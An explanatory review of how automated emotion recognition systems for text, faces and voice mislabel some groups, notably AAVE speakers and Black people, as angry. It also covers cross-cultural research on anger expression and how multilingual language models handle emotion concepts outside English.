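# Cultural and demographic bias in automated emotion recognition, and the risk of mislabelling groups as angry

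## What emotion recognition systems do, and what a wrong anger label is

Emotion recognition systems assign an emotion label or score to a person based on text, face, voice or a combination. Software has attempted this for decades. Khan and Stinson (2025) report in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* that ten Japanese women posed six facial expressions in 1998 for JAFFE, an early collection of photographs for emotion recognition. Companies and researchers now apply the software to product reviews, well-being monitoring, mental health and hiring. A wrong label may do much more harm in a job interview than in an analysis of product reviews. Rhue (2018) noted in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* that some companies were developing software to scan the faces in a crowd for threats, and that they named anger as one of the signs.

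Several studies since then have reported that some systems wrongly label people as angry more often in some groups than in others. The evidence mainly concerns Black people and speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a rule-governed variety of English common in many African American communities. Not all African Americans speak AAVE, and some of its speakers are not African American. Researchers usually compare it with General American English (GAE), the variety used in most American media and schooling, which has no marked ethnic or regional features. Other studies test whether language models, the programs behind chatbots, associate particular emotions with a person's gender, race or nationality. The findings differ, partly because the studies measure different things.

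### From input to label

Emotion recognition systems take text, an image or video of a face, or a voice recording as input. The simplest text systems count the words that match a lexicon, which is a list of words labelled with emotions. Others use a neural network, which turns the text into numbers and uses them to compute a score for each emotion. A cut-off then converts the scores into labels. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, ran both kinds of system on tweets and counted an emotion as present when its score reached 0.05, which is a low cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more of the real anger but also labels more calm messages as angry, so an error rate describes a system only at a particular cut-off.

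Large language models need no separate scoring step. Dorn and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini and several other models a written instruction, and the models returned a list of emotions with an intensity for each. Nobody has set the point at which these models label mild irritation as "anger".

Face systems have changed in a similar way. Older ones measured features designed by hand, such as local patterns of light and dark, and passed them to a simple classifier. Over the past decade, neural networks that learn their own features have replaced these, and the newest systems combine vision with language and can explain their answers in words (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026, *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era*). Some programs first detect "action units", which are single visible movements of the face. For example, raised cheeks together with upturned lip corners count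 as a happy face.

For voices, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, used WavLM, a neural network already trained on speech recordings without emotion labels. They averaged its internal numbers over each clip and trained output layers on the averages. A text model can also work on a transcript of the same clip. On podcast speech, the audio model was about twice as good as the text models at judging how agitated a speaker sounded, but on one set of monologues the text models were better at judging whether the mood was good or bad.

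Most of these systems, whatever their input, learn from examples labelled by people called annotators. Researchers then test the system against another set of annotators' labels, which they treat as correct.

### Categories and scales

Many systems choose from a short list of categories. The most common list comes from the psychologist Paul Ekman, who proposed six basic emotions (happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust) and argued that all humans share them, a claim that is still disputed. Some lists are longer, including a popular one with 27 emotions plus "neutral".

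A system also doesn't have to choose a single category. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in more than 30 languages in which a text could carry several emotions at once. Annotators rated each emotion from 0 (absent) to 3 (high), and the organisers counted it as present if at least two annotators chose it and the average rating exceeded 0.5. If two of five annotators rated anger as 1 and the rest rated it as 0, the average would be 0.4 and the text would be labelled not angry. If one of those two had rated it as 2 instead, the average would be 0.6 and the text would be labelled angry. The labels used to judge a system therefore depend on a cut-off, as the system's own labels do.

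The main alternative to categories is a pair of scales. Valence runs from negative to positive, and arousal, which some authors call activation, runs from calm to excited. Anger usually has negative valence and high arousal. *Datasets for Valence and Arousal Inference* (2025) argues that scales often work better than categories because they capture finer gradations, and gives the example of anger and excitement, which are both high in arousal but differ in valence.

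The same two scales do much worse at separating anger from other unpleasant states. *MAJIC* (2026), which presents a speech system, converts categories into coordinates and gives anger, fear and disgust the same point, valence −1 and arousal +1. Anyone who translated that point back into "angry" would mislabel every frightened speaker. A third scale, dominance, can help. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) uses the scales to distinguish "hot" anger, which has high arousal, from "cold" anger, which has low arousal. Both are high in dominance. A rule that defined anger as "negative and agitated" would miss cold anger.

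### Felt, expressed and perceived emotion

"Angry" can refer to what a person feels, what they express, or what observers perceive, and a system can be right about one of these and wrong about the others. Suppose an airline cancels a woman's flight and she writes to the help desk, "Wonderful, thank you so much." She may be furious, and she may want the message to show it or may be trying to stay polite. The clerk may perceive anger in either case.

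Researchers differ in whether they try to identify the emotion others perceive or the emotion a person feels. Muhammad and colleagues chose perceived emotion, which they defined as "the emotion most people believe the speaker might have felt". Georgiou and colleagues use the term "facial expression recognition" only for identifying what the face displays, and "facial affect recognition" for attempts to infer the hidden state behind it. Product names and headlines rarely make this distinction.

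*Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger, 2026) compares the emotions people felt, the emotions they expressed in social media posts, and the emotions readers perceived. The researchers collected 7,200 posts from the people who wrote them, along with the emotion each writer felt at the event and the one they put into the post. Three readers then judged each of 1,440 posts. Agreement was measured with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both catching an emotion and not overcalling it. For anger, readers agreed with one another at 0.52 and with the writer's account of the post at 0.44, or 0.47 when the majority of the three readers was used. So readers share an idea of what an angry post looks like, and it differs from the writer's. Qwen3-VL, an 8-billion-parameter open model, scored 0.52 for anger against the writers' accounts of the same posts, slightly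 better than the readers.

An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gathered 729 posts from 123 authors and compared the authors' own emotion labels with those given by outside readers and five language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agreement with the authors was poor to fair. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. The survey asked authors which emotions their post expressed, so the mismatch is between expression and perception, although the paper describes the authors' labels as private states. The readers' and models' labels may have matched what the authors felt even less closely.

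The starkest results come from speech. El-Tawil and colleagues trained models on observers' ratings of podcast speech and tested them on monologues whose speakers had rated their own state immediately afterwards. They measured agreement with a concordance coefficient, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The audio model predicted observers' ratings of arousal at 0.48 but the speakers' own ratings at only 0.03. For valence, the drop was smaller, from 0.42 to 0.26. But on a second dataset, of acted conversations, the same model predicted self-reported arousal at 0.53. Those speakers had rated themselves while watching the recording, so they were also judging as observers. The best models also predicted self-reported valence at 0.7 to 0.8 when the content mattered a great deal to the speaker. The study had no category for anger, but arousal is one of the two scales used to place it,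 and on the monologues the audio model's arousal estimates barely agreed with how agitated the speakers said they felt.

An anger label is false when there is no anger by the chosen standard of truth. Some labels that are false when the standard is the writer's own report would be true if the standard were the judgment of three strangers.

### Counting the errors

Once there is a standard, errors can be counted. The example below uses two groups of 1,000 messages, each with 200 angry messages. Its figures are invented except for the two false positive rates, which Dorn and colleagues measured on tweets for SpanEmo, a widely used text model. The rate was 25% for tweets with few AAVE features and 60% for tweets with many.

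| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Angry messages | 200 | 200 |
| – labelled angry | 160 | 160 |
| – missed | 40 | 40 |
| Messages without anger | 800 | 800 |
| – labelled angry | 200 | 480 |
| – correctly left alone | 600 | 320 |
| All messages labelled angry | 360 | 640 |
| **False negative rate** | 40 / 200 = 20% | 40 / 200 = 20% |
| **False positive rate** | 200 / 800 = 25% | 480 / 800 = 60% |
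| **Precision** | 160 / 360 = 44% | 160 / 640 = 25% |

The false negative rate is the share of angry messages that the system misses. It is the same in both groups here, so a test that measured only how much real anger the system catches would find no difference between them. The false positive rate is the share of messages without anger that the system labels as angry. A calm message from someone in group B has a 60% chance of getting an anger label.

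Precision, the share of anger labels that are correct, is another way to measure the same errors. A moderator who opens only the flagged messages would find anger in nearly half of those from group A and a quarter of those from group B.

Precision also depends on how common anger is. If each group had half as many angry messages, 100 instead of 200, and the same system caught 80 of them with unchanged false positive rates, precision would fall to 26% in group A and 13% in group B. Two groups can therefore differ in precision just because one is angry less often, which is a reason to look at the false positive rate first.

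### Three places where group membership enters

A study of bias needs a group cue, and the cue can attach to three different people.

A wrong anger label can apply to the person who wrote the tweet or whose face or voice was recorded. Dorn and colleagues used real tweets, and Rhue used photographs of professional basketball players. Only tests of this kind measure whether a system misreads real people's expressions.

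A wrong anger label can attach to a person described in a text. For *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) wrote 8,640 short sentences, such as "This man made me feel angry" and the same sentence with "woman". Nobody wrote these sentences in anger. The systems had to rate the writer's emotion, and in this example the angry person is the writer, not the man. Kiritchenko and Mohammad say they did not examine how accurate the systems are on text written by different groups.

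An anger label can also attach to a character that the model plays. A persona prompt instructs a language model to answer as a person of a stated group. In *Angry Men, Sad Women*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) gave models instructions such as "Take the role of a man", described an event ("When I had a serious argument with a dear person"), and asked what main emotion they would feel. This task is emotion attribution, which means predicting what someone would feel in a situation without any expression from that person to read. A model that answers "anger" for men and "sadness" for women has reproduced a stereotype, but the persona test does not show whether it would also misread an angry email from a woman.

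In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) distinguish their work from the persona study because they asked models how a person in an image caption feels, instead of how the model would feel. That is closer to recognition, but the model still reads a third party's description, not the person's own words or face.

### Four study designs

**Comparison with a standard of truth** provides the figures for a table like the one above. It needs a label for every message or face in the test, and it is the only one of the four designs that yields false positive and false negative rates. Dorn and colleagues had 875 tweets labelled and, for those dense in AAVE, relied only on African American annotators who speak it. The choice of annotators matters because their mistakes become part of the standard. If the annotators overread anger in one group,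 a system that makes the same mistake will score well.

**Matching on expression** avoids the need for emotion labels by comparing people with the same expression. In 2018 the commercial program Face++ rated Black players' faces twice as angry as white players' on average, according to The Conversation's *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*. The Black players might have smiled less in their photographs, so Rhue compared players with the same degree of smile. Face++ still rated the Black players angrier. Microsoft's program scored Black players as more contemptuous when the expression was ambiguous, but the gap disappeared as the smile widened. Matching controls only for what the researcher has measured, though, so players with equal smiles could still differ in other features, such as the position of their eyebrows.

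Khan and Stinson also used smiles as a partial check on the label. They tested two face models and looked at the faces the models had labelled with a negative emotion (anger, sadness, contempt or disgust). Of the faces that observers had classed as white, 23.4% were smiling, compared with 33% of those classed as Black. These percentages are shares of the negatively labelled faces, so they resemble precision and would rise for any group that smiled more in its photographs. A false positive rate would instead be the share of all smiling faces that received a negative label.

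**The swap test** changes only the group cue in an input and checks whether the output changes. If "Darnell" gets a higher anger score than "Adam" in an otherwise identical sentence, the name caused the difference. Of the 46 systems that Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested for anger, 28 gave consistently higher scores to sentences with African American first names, 7 gave lower scores and 11 showed no significant difference. The gaps were small, typically under 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Herbert and colleagues swapped "man" and "woman" in 1,000 captions and found no significant difference in anger labels in any of six models, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. Their test compared totals, so a caption labelled angry only with "man" could cancel out another labelled angry only with "woman".

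A swap test cannot show which of two differing outputs is wrong, or how often the system errs on messages that people actually write. Herbert and colleagues used equal labels for men and women as their standard, but added that real expression may differ by gender, in which case equal labels would be inaccurate. Dialect is even harder to test this way, because rewriting an AAVE tweet in General American English changes the words that carry the emotion as well as the dialect.

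**Comparison of label frequencies** is the cheapest design, since it requires no truth labels, no matching and no rewriting. The researcher runs the system on each group's messages and counts. The trouble is that the count mixes two things. If *p* is the share of messages that are truly angry, then

share labelled angry = *p* × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate.

A system can have the same error rates for two groups and still label one group's messages angry more often. Suppose it misses 20% of angry messages and labels 10% of calm messages angry in both groups. If 10% of the first group's messages are angry and 30% of the second's are, the system labels 17% of the first group's messages angry and 31% of the second's. A system can also label both groups angry equally often while mislabelling calm messages from one group more often. If the false positive rate in the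 first group were about 26%, the system would label 31% of each group's messages angry, but a calm message from the first group would be more than twice as likely to be mislabelled.

Dorn and colleagues also ran their models over 2.7 million tweets from Los Angeles and found more anger labels in neighbourhoods with a larger share of African American residents (a correlation of 0.27, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Annotators had labelled only the sample of 875, so the correlation could come from misread dialect, from real differences in what people tweeted about between 2010 and 2014, or from both. The errors in the labelled sample make misread dialect a credible explanation, but they don't rule out real differences.

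## How emotions and their expression differ across cultures

A single short list of emotions works well for everyone only if anger is much the same everywhere and people show it in much the same way. Otherwise, a system can misread some groups even when its annotators were careful and fair. Psychologists have argued for more than fifty years about how much anger and its expression vary across cultures, mostly drawing on studies that use photographs of faces.

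### Basic-emotion theory

In Ekman's theory, the basic emotions are products of evolution. Each is supposed to have its own triggers, bodily changes and facial expression (Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues, 2026, *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*). For example, a lowered brow with tightened eyelids counts as a sign of anger.

The main evidence comes from forced-choice experiments. The experimenter either shows a photograph of a posed face and asks which emotion word from a list fits best, or tells a short story and asks which of two or three faces matches it. Westerners pick the expected word about 85% of the time, according to Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University and a leading critic of the theory. Rates are lower in eastern cultures. According to *Chapter 9*, a Penn State textbook chapter on anger, Ekman and colleagues found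 in 1987 that most participants in each of ten cultures recognised anger in faces. Fear was harder to recognise. In a 1989 study described in the same textbook, 71% of Americans but only 31% of Japanese participants correctly identified photographs of fear, and about half of the Japanese participants chose surprise.

People who watch the same films may have learned the same facial expressions from them, so isolated communities provide a stronger test of whether expressions are shared across cultures. Ekman asked members of the Fore, a people of Papua New Guinea, to show how their faces would look if they were the person in a short story. He then played videos of nine of them to 34 American students, who chose from six emotion words and so would be right about 17% of the time by guessing. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that the students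 were right for 73% of the happy faces, 68% of the sad ones, 51% of the angry ones and 46% of the disgusted ones. Surprise (27%) and fear (18%) were not reliably above chance. The students recognised Fore anger three times as often as they would have by guessing, but still got it wrong about half the time.

### Two rival accounts

In Barrett's constructionist alternative, people have a basic sense of whether they feel good or bad and calm or agitated, and they turn it into "anger" or "fear" using concepts learned from their language and culture. They use the same concepts to interpret other people's faces. A forced-choice experiment therefore gives participants part of the answer by supplying emotion words. Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014), in *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, counted only six earlier experiments comparing Westerners with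 isolated peoples. The four that supplied emotion words or stories found robust agreement, and the two that didn't found no evidence of universal recognition.

The psychologist Alan Fridlund argues that facial expressions serve to influence other people, whatever the person making them feels. Someone might pout to get help or comfort after an injury or as part of a confidence trick. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of winning judo fighters that fit this view. Many psychologists treat a broad, cheek-raising smile as a sign of real happiness, but whether the fighters smiled this way depended more on whether they were interacting with an audience than on how happy they reported being. In the first study, only 8 of 55 winners smiled this way, all during a social interaction.

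In Fridlund's view, a scowl means something closer to "back off" than "I am angry", while Barrett's view implies that the correct label depends on whose concepts it comes from.

### Sorting faces without words

Gendron and colleagues tested how people from two cultures sort facial expressions with and without hearing emotion words. They recruited 65 Himba, semi-nomadic herders in north-western Namibia with little exposure to Western culture, and 68 visitors to a museum in Boston. They included 54 of the Himba in the analysis. Participants sorted 36 photographs into piles so that everyone pictured in a pile felt the same emotion. The photographs showed six African American models, each posing anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and a neutral face. Some participants heard the six emotion words, or their translations, before and during the task, and the others did not.

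Without hearing emotion words, the Americans sorted smiling, scowling, wide-eyed and neutral faces into separate piles but mixed sad faces with disgusted ones. The Himba also grouped smiling and wide-eyed faces but did not separate out the scowling ones. When asked what was in their piles, the Americans used 4.45 emotion words on average and the Himba 0.81. The Himba more often named actions, such as laughing or looking at something. Hearing the words helped the Americans produce six clear groups, while the Himba still had clear groups only for smiling and wide-eyed faces. On a score for keeping faces of the same posed emotion together, the Himba averaged 49.6% and the Americans 67.1%.

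When the researchers checked the photographs with online raters, the raters saw some other emotion in three of the six anger poses. This weakness alone probably doesn't explain why the Himba made no group of scowling faces, because the Americans sorted the same photographs and did make one.

Later work mostly supports Gendron's team. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* describes two studies in northern Tanzania that found little evidence of universal emotion perception. Gendron (2015) reported that Himba listeners could tell positive from negative vocal sounds but could not pick out categories such as anger or fear. Ekman and three colleagues disputed this, saying their reanalysis of their own Himba recordings ruled out the possibility that listeners were only telling positive sounds from negative ones.

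### Anger in Kilivila

A study in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea found that people there connected anger with a different face. Crivelli, Russell and colleagues (2016), in *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society*, showed 72 adolescents photographs of one woman making six faces. Half of the participants matched the faces to emotion words in Kilivila, the local language, and half matched them to social messages. For a message of threat, 69% chose the gasping face, with wide eyes and parted lips, which Westerners usually read as fear. The emotion words gave these results:

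| Kilivila word | Nearest English word | Face chosen most often | Face predicted by basic-emotion theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| *mwasawa* | happiness | smile, 100% | smile, 100% |
| *ninamwau* | sadness | pout, 53% | pout, 53% |
| *leya* | anger | gasp, 56% | scowl, 6% |
| *kokola* | fear | gasp, 39% | gasp, 39% |
| *minena* | disgust | scowl, 36% | wrinkled nose, 22% |

The researchers spoke Kilivila and, after months of fieldwork, chose *leya* as the closest match for "anger". Only 2 of the 36 participants matched *leya* to the scowl, while 5 chose the scowl for "she is hungry", which was included as a control.

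A face system that had learned the Western pairings would label a Trobriander's gasp "fear" and could miss anger, because more of these adolescents connected the gasp with *leya* than with *kokola*. It would label a scowl "angry", although they connected that face mostly with *minena*. If the islanders' own reading is the standard of truth, many of those "angry" labels would be false.

Translating the output wouldn't fully solve the problem. The gasp was the most common choice for both *leya* and *kokola*, and 28% chose it for *minena*. Crivelli and colleagues suggest that Kilivila emotion words may cover a broader range than English ones, so "anger" and *leya* may overlap but not mean the same thing.

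In a second study, participants heard that a man was about to attack someone and picked his face from four photographs, which avoided the need to translate emotion words. Of 58 Trobrianders, 78% chose the gasping face and 16% the scowling one. Among 58 Spanish adolescents, the scowling face was the most common choice, at 47%. The odds of choosing the gasping face were about 49 times higher for Trobrianders than for Spaniards, though with samples this small the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 163.

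Each study used still photographs of a single European model, and neither recorded the faces Trobrianders make when angry. Suttie (2017) reports that the psychologist Disa Sauter also questioned whether Crivelli's findings are consistent across papers. However, the second study answers one objection by finding the same link between gasping and threat with a new model, task and participants.

### Words for anger in 2,474 languages

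Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, compared far more cultures by studying words instead of faces. They looked for cases where a language uses one word for two concepts, which may mean that its speakers see the concepts as similar. Persian, for example, has a word that means both "grief" and "regret", while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one that means both "grief" and "anxiety". The researchers mapped these links for 24 emotion concepts in 2,474 languages and compared the maps of 20 language families.

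The maps differed widely. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more similarity than chance, pairs of language families averaged 0.09 for emotions and 0.35 for colours. With a stricter filter that removed unreliable comparisons, the averages were 0.22 and 0.41. "Anger" was close to "envy" in the Nakh-Daghestanian languages of the Caucasus, and close to "hate", "bad" and "proud" in the Austronesian family, which includes Kilivila. Geographically closer families had somewhat more similar maps, as expected if people inherit or borrow emotion concepts.

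But in every language family that the researchers could model, either valence or arousal best predicted which emotions belonged together. Valence was the best predictor in 13 families and arousal in 6. This suggests that the two scales may apply more consistently across languages than a word such as "anger" does.

The evidence is indirect, because people can tell two feelings apart even when their language has one word for both. Persian speakers, for example, can presumably distinguish grief from regret.

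### How often angry people scowl

A system that looked for scowls would miss angry people who don't scowl, even if everyone read a scowl as anger. One analysis that Barrett and colleagues relied on in their review combined 47 studies with 3,599 participants, and found that people made the expected face in 19% of emotional episodes on average. Barrett told The Times that the figure for anger is about 25% (*Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions*, 2019). Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* gives 35%, but that includes faces with only some of the movements of a scowl.

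In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found that, across the six basic emotions together, people showed the complete predicted expression in about 13% of cases, or 23% when partial expressions were also counted. They found a correlation of 0.30 between the intensity of the emotion and the intensity of the facial expression, and concluded that emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

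A 2023 reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. It pointed out that the association was larger than 76% of the combined effects previously reported in personality and social psychology, and argued that the analysis had left out relevant studies that would have made the association even larger.

The reply is right that the link is real and, by the standards of psychology, strong, but the link is too weak for labelling individuals. A correlation of 0.30 means that differences in emotional intensity account for only about 9% of the variation in facial intensity (0.30 squared). Labelling anger from scowls also requires knowing how often people scowl when they aren't angry, which most studies don't report. Suppose people are angry in 100 of 1,000 moments, and that they scowl in 25 of those and in 5% (45) of the other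 900. A system that labelled every scowl "angry" would miss 75 of the 100 angry moments, and 45 of its 70 anger labels would be false. The 5% is invented for illustration.

Posed faces match the theory much better. Barrett and colleagues describe one study of students in Canada and Gabon and another of students in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States. Together, the studies gave moderate to strong evidence of a common pose for anger, with some cultural variation. Posed faces are also common in training datasets that are supposed to show natural expressions. Khan and Stinson judged 46.5% of the images they sampled from AffectNet and 35.3% of those from RAF-DB to be posed. A model trained on these images may be better at recognising the common pose for anger than at recognising when people are angry.

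### Evidence for shared expressions

The largest study in favour of shared expressions is *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020), which analysed 6 million videos of everyday life from 144 countries. Working with a team at Google, the researchers trained one neural network to recognise 16 kinds of expression and used others to identify what was happening in each video, such as a wedding or a sporting event. About 70% of the associations between expressions and events were shared across 12 world regions. "Triumph", for instance, often appeared at sporting events. *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) adds that up to 30% varied between regions, and that neighbouring regions were generally more alike than distant ones.

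The network learned its labels from English-speaking raters in India, according to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*. Barrett objected that all the raters came from one culture and had to choose emotion words such as "anger" instead of descriptions such as "scowl". But mislabelling expressions would not necessarily hide cultural differences. If people in one region gasped when they threatened someone, the network might label their faces "fear", but that label would then appear at fights there and not elsewhere, so the difference could still show up when regions were compared. A more serious limit, which Cowen acknowledged, is that the videos show where expressions occur but not what anyone feels. They also come from places where people upload videos, so shared media could explain some of the similarity.

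In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), including Cowen and Keltner, asked 5,833 participants in six countries to imitate the expressions in thousands of natural photographs. The participants then rated their imitations for 48 emotions and mental states, in their own languages. Using a neural network designed to ignore the participants' appearance, the researchers found 28 distinct dimensions of meaning in the facial movements. If faces can convey that many meanings, a list of six or seven emotions omits most of them.

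Gallant and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of how people produce facial expressions, rather than how they recognise them, and concluded that production is largely universal with cultural nuances. One study found similar expressions of victory and defeat among 84 athletes from many countries at the 2004 Olympics. However, most of the reviewed studies compared people from industrialised countries, often North Americans with East Asians. In 2019, Barrett and colleagues found no study that had systematically measured spontaneous facial expressions during emotional events in a remote society.

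Critics of universalism also sometimes attack a stronger claim than its supporters make. Keltner and a co-author noted that Darwin considered only a specific set of expressions universal. The evidence supports a modest version of the theory. Smiling was linked to happiness in every group described here, and people in many countries share an idea of what an angry face looks like. They also scowl more often when angry than chance would predict. A scowl is therefore some evidence of anger, but only weak evidence about any one person. In communities like the Trobrianders, reading it as anger may be a mistake.

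### Display rules and the in-group advantage

Basic-emotion theorists explain much of the variation by display rules, the social norms people learn about when and how strongly to show an emotion. These rules can hide an expression that would otherwise appear. In a classic experiment that Gallant and colleagues describe, Japanese and American students watched stressful films. The two groups showed a similar range of expressions, but when a high-status experimenter was in the room, the Japanese students covered their negative feelings with smiles while the Americans' expressions stayed the same. A facial emotion recognition system would probably have labelled the smiling students happy.

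Display rules can explain almost any mismatch after the fact, so that explanation is convincing only when a study compares the same people in different company, as this one did. Display rules also can't easily explain the Trobriand results, because those participants were interpreting photographs rather than expressing their own feelings.

Culture also affects how well people read each other's emotions. Weisbuch and Ambady (2008), in *Affective Divergence*, cite a meta-analysis that found people generally better at recognising emotion in the faces, bodies and voices of their own group, an effect called the in-group advantage. *Vocal communication across cultures* describes one explanation, "dialect theory", in which groups develop small differences in how they express emotion, much like accents. It notes that these differences must have limits, since no group is likely to use a frown as a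 smile.

The advantage doesn't appear in every test. When Weisbuch and Ambady checked their photographs with 12 white and Asian students, the students recognised fear about equally well on white faces (77.5%) and Black faces (75%), and joy perfectly on both. However, the researchers had deliberately picked clear expressions of similar intensity, and ordinary expressions may be harder to read. In emotion recognition, out-group annotators will probably miss or misread some cues that in-group annotators understand. This can happen without prejudice, although prejudice can add more errors.

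### How a fixed list of labels produces errors

A system with a fixed list of emotions relies on the assumptions that the list includes what the person is expressing, that cues mean what they meant in the training data, and that a cue of a given strength always indicates the same strength of emotion. Cultural differences can make any of these assumptions false.

Classifiers can mislabel an expression when their list of emotions has no category for it. Many divide 100% among the listed emotions, so if someone scowls in concentration and the list has no such option, "angry" may get the largest share. Translation can cause the same problem. If a language has one word for both anger and envy and researchers translate it as "anger", envious messages will end up with anger labels. Language models could make a similar substitution when they label text in languages other than English. More training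 examples won't help as long as the list lacks the right category.

**The cue means something else.** The system's list of labels may be adequate, but it has learned the wrong meaning of the cue for this group. The clearest case is the Trobriand gasp, which could lead the system to miss anger, while the scowl could lead it to label anger falsely. Training on examples labelled by members of the group could in principle correct this, provided the system can tell which community's conventions apply.

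Two groups may use the same cue for the same emotion but differ in how strongly they usually show it. Gallant and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers held infants' arms still and showed them a growling toy gorilla. American infants lowered their brows, a standard sign of anger, more than Japanese and Chinese infants did. The evidence is mixed, though, because a similar study of Japanese and American infants found no difference in the kinds of faces they made, only in how quickly they responded.

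A modest difference in how intensely groups express emotion can produce a large difference in error rates when a system applies a cut-off. Suppose a hypothetical voice system scores anger from 0 to 1 and labels anything above 0.5 "angry". If calm speakers average 0.30 in one group and 0.45 in a livelier group, and scores in both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, the system would label about 2% of calm speakers in the first group angry and about 31% in the livelier group. In a more restrained group, where even angry speakers average only 0.45 with the same spread, it would miss about 69% of them.

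## How language models represent emotion in other languages and nations

Language models learn what emotion words mean from their training text, which for most models is mainly English. A model can therefore write fluent Japanese or Swahili while sorting emotions into English categories. Researchers have looked for this pattern in models' internal representations, their scores on text in other languages, and the emotions they assign to people of different nationalities.

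### How English concepts can spread

A language model represents a word or sentence as a long list of numbers called an embedding. Training gives similar embeddings to words that people use in similar contexts, so "furious" ends up near "angry". A multilingual model represents all its languages in the same space, and training can pull the other languages towards English, partly because much of the text covers the same topics in several languages, as Wikipedia does. Some developers also train the model to give a sentence and its English translation the same embedding. That helps with tasks such as search, but it erases any difference in meaning between the two. A model trained this way on Kilivila would give *leya* the same embedding as "anger", even though Trobrianders connect *leya* with a different facial expression.

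*Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2023) compares how RoBERTa, a family of small language models, represents emotions in different languages. The researchers translated 271 English emotion words into Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, put them into phrases such as "I feel joy", and measured how far apart the models placed the phrases within each language. If the models arrange emotions similarly in two languages, the distances in those languages correlate.

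| Language | Correlation with English, separate models for each language | Correlation with English, one multilingual model |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Japanese | 0.06 | 0.49 |

The low figures for separate models are partly due to differences in training data. Even for English, the separate model and the multilingual one correlated at only 0.76. The word list also started from English, so it left out Chinese emotion words with no English counterpart, and its 271 words became only 210 different Chinese ones. But the correlation rose sharply in all three languages, which is hard to explain without some shift towards English.

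Havaldar and colleagues also put 19 questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and eight volunteers rated how natural the answers would be from a native speaker. When the researchers told GPT-4 in English that it lived in Japan and asked how it would feel about confronting a friend in the friend's home, it said it would feel nervous. When they asked in Japanese, it said this would be fun and exciting. Chinese and Japanese prompts generally produced less appropriate answers than English prompts that named the country. The study used only eight raters and treated each language as a single culture, grouping Spain with Mexico.

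Later work on models' internal representations is more favourable. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) built separate maps of 26 emotions in English and Chinese from the internal features of models including Llama 3 8B, and found that the maps matched human ratings. *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure* (2026) found meaningful differences between English, Spanish, French and Mandarin in how models relate emotion words. Newer models may therefore keep more of each language's own structure than RoBERTa did, but these findings do not show whether they use it when they label someone's message.

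English emotion categories can also spread through training data. In *Multilingual Multi-Label Emotion Classification at Scale with Synthetic Data*, Borisov (2026) generated more than a million artificial examples in 23 languages, all labelled using the same set of 11 emotions. The examples were meant to suit each culture, but Borisov checked the resulting models against human labels only in English, Arabic and Spanish.

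### Scores on text in other languages

*BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test. Fluent speakers labelled nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages for perceived emotion. The researchers then gave five language models eight labelled examples each and asked them to label the rest. The SemEval competition run by Muhammad and colleagues used most of the same texts, but let teams train systems on thousands of examples. The scores below are F1, averaged over the emotions.

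| Language | Qwen2.5-72B with eight examples | Best competition system |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Latin American Spanish | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| English | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Mozambican Portuguese | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Swahili | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Emakhuwa | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Hindi's lead over English may reflect differences in the data rather than a better understanding of Hindi. Annotators wrote the Hindi sentences to be emotional, and most carry a single label, whereas the English texts came from social media. Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, can be compared more fairly with Mozambican Portuguese because its texts are translations of the Portuguese ones, with almost the same content. Qwen scored half as high on Emakhuwa as on Portuguese.

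A shortage of labelled examples can't fully explain the gap between Swahili and English. The competition supplied 3,307 training texts in Swahili and 2,768 in English, yet the best Swahili system's F1 score was less than half that of the best English one. The models had probably seen far less Swahili than English before this training. F1 falls with both missed emotions and false labels, so these scores don't show how many Swahili speakers the systems would wrongly label as angry.

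### The same event in different countries

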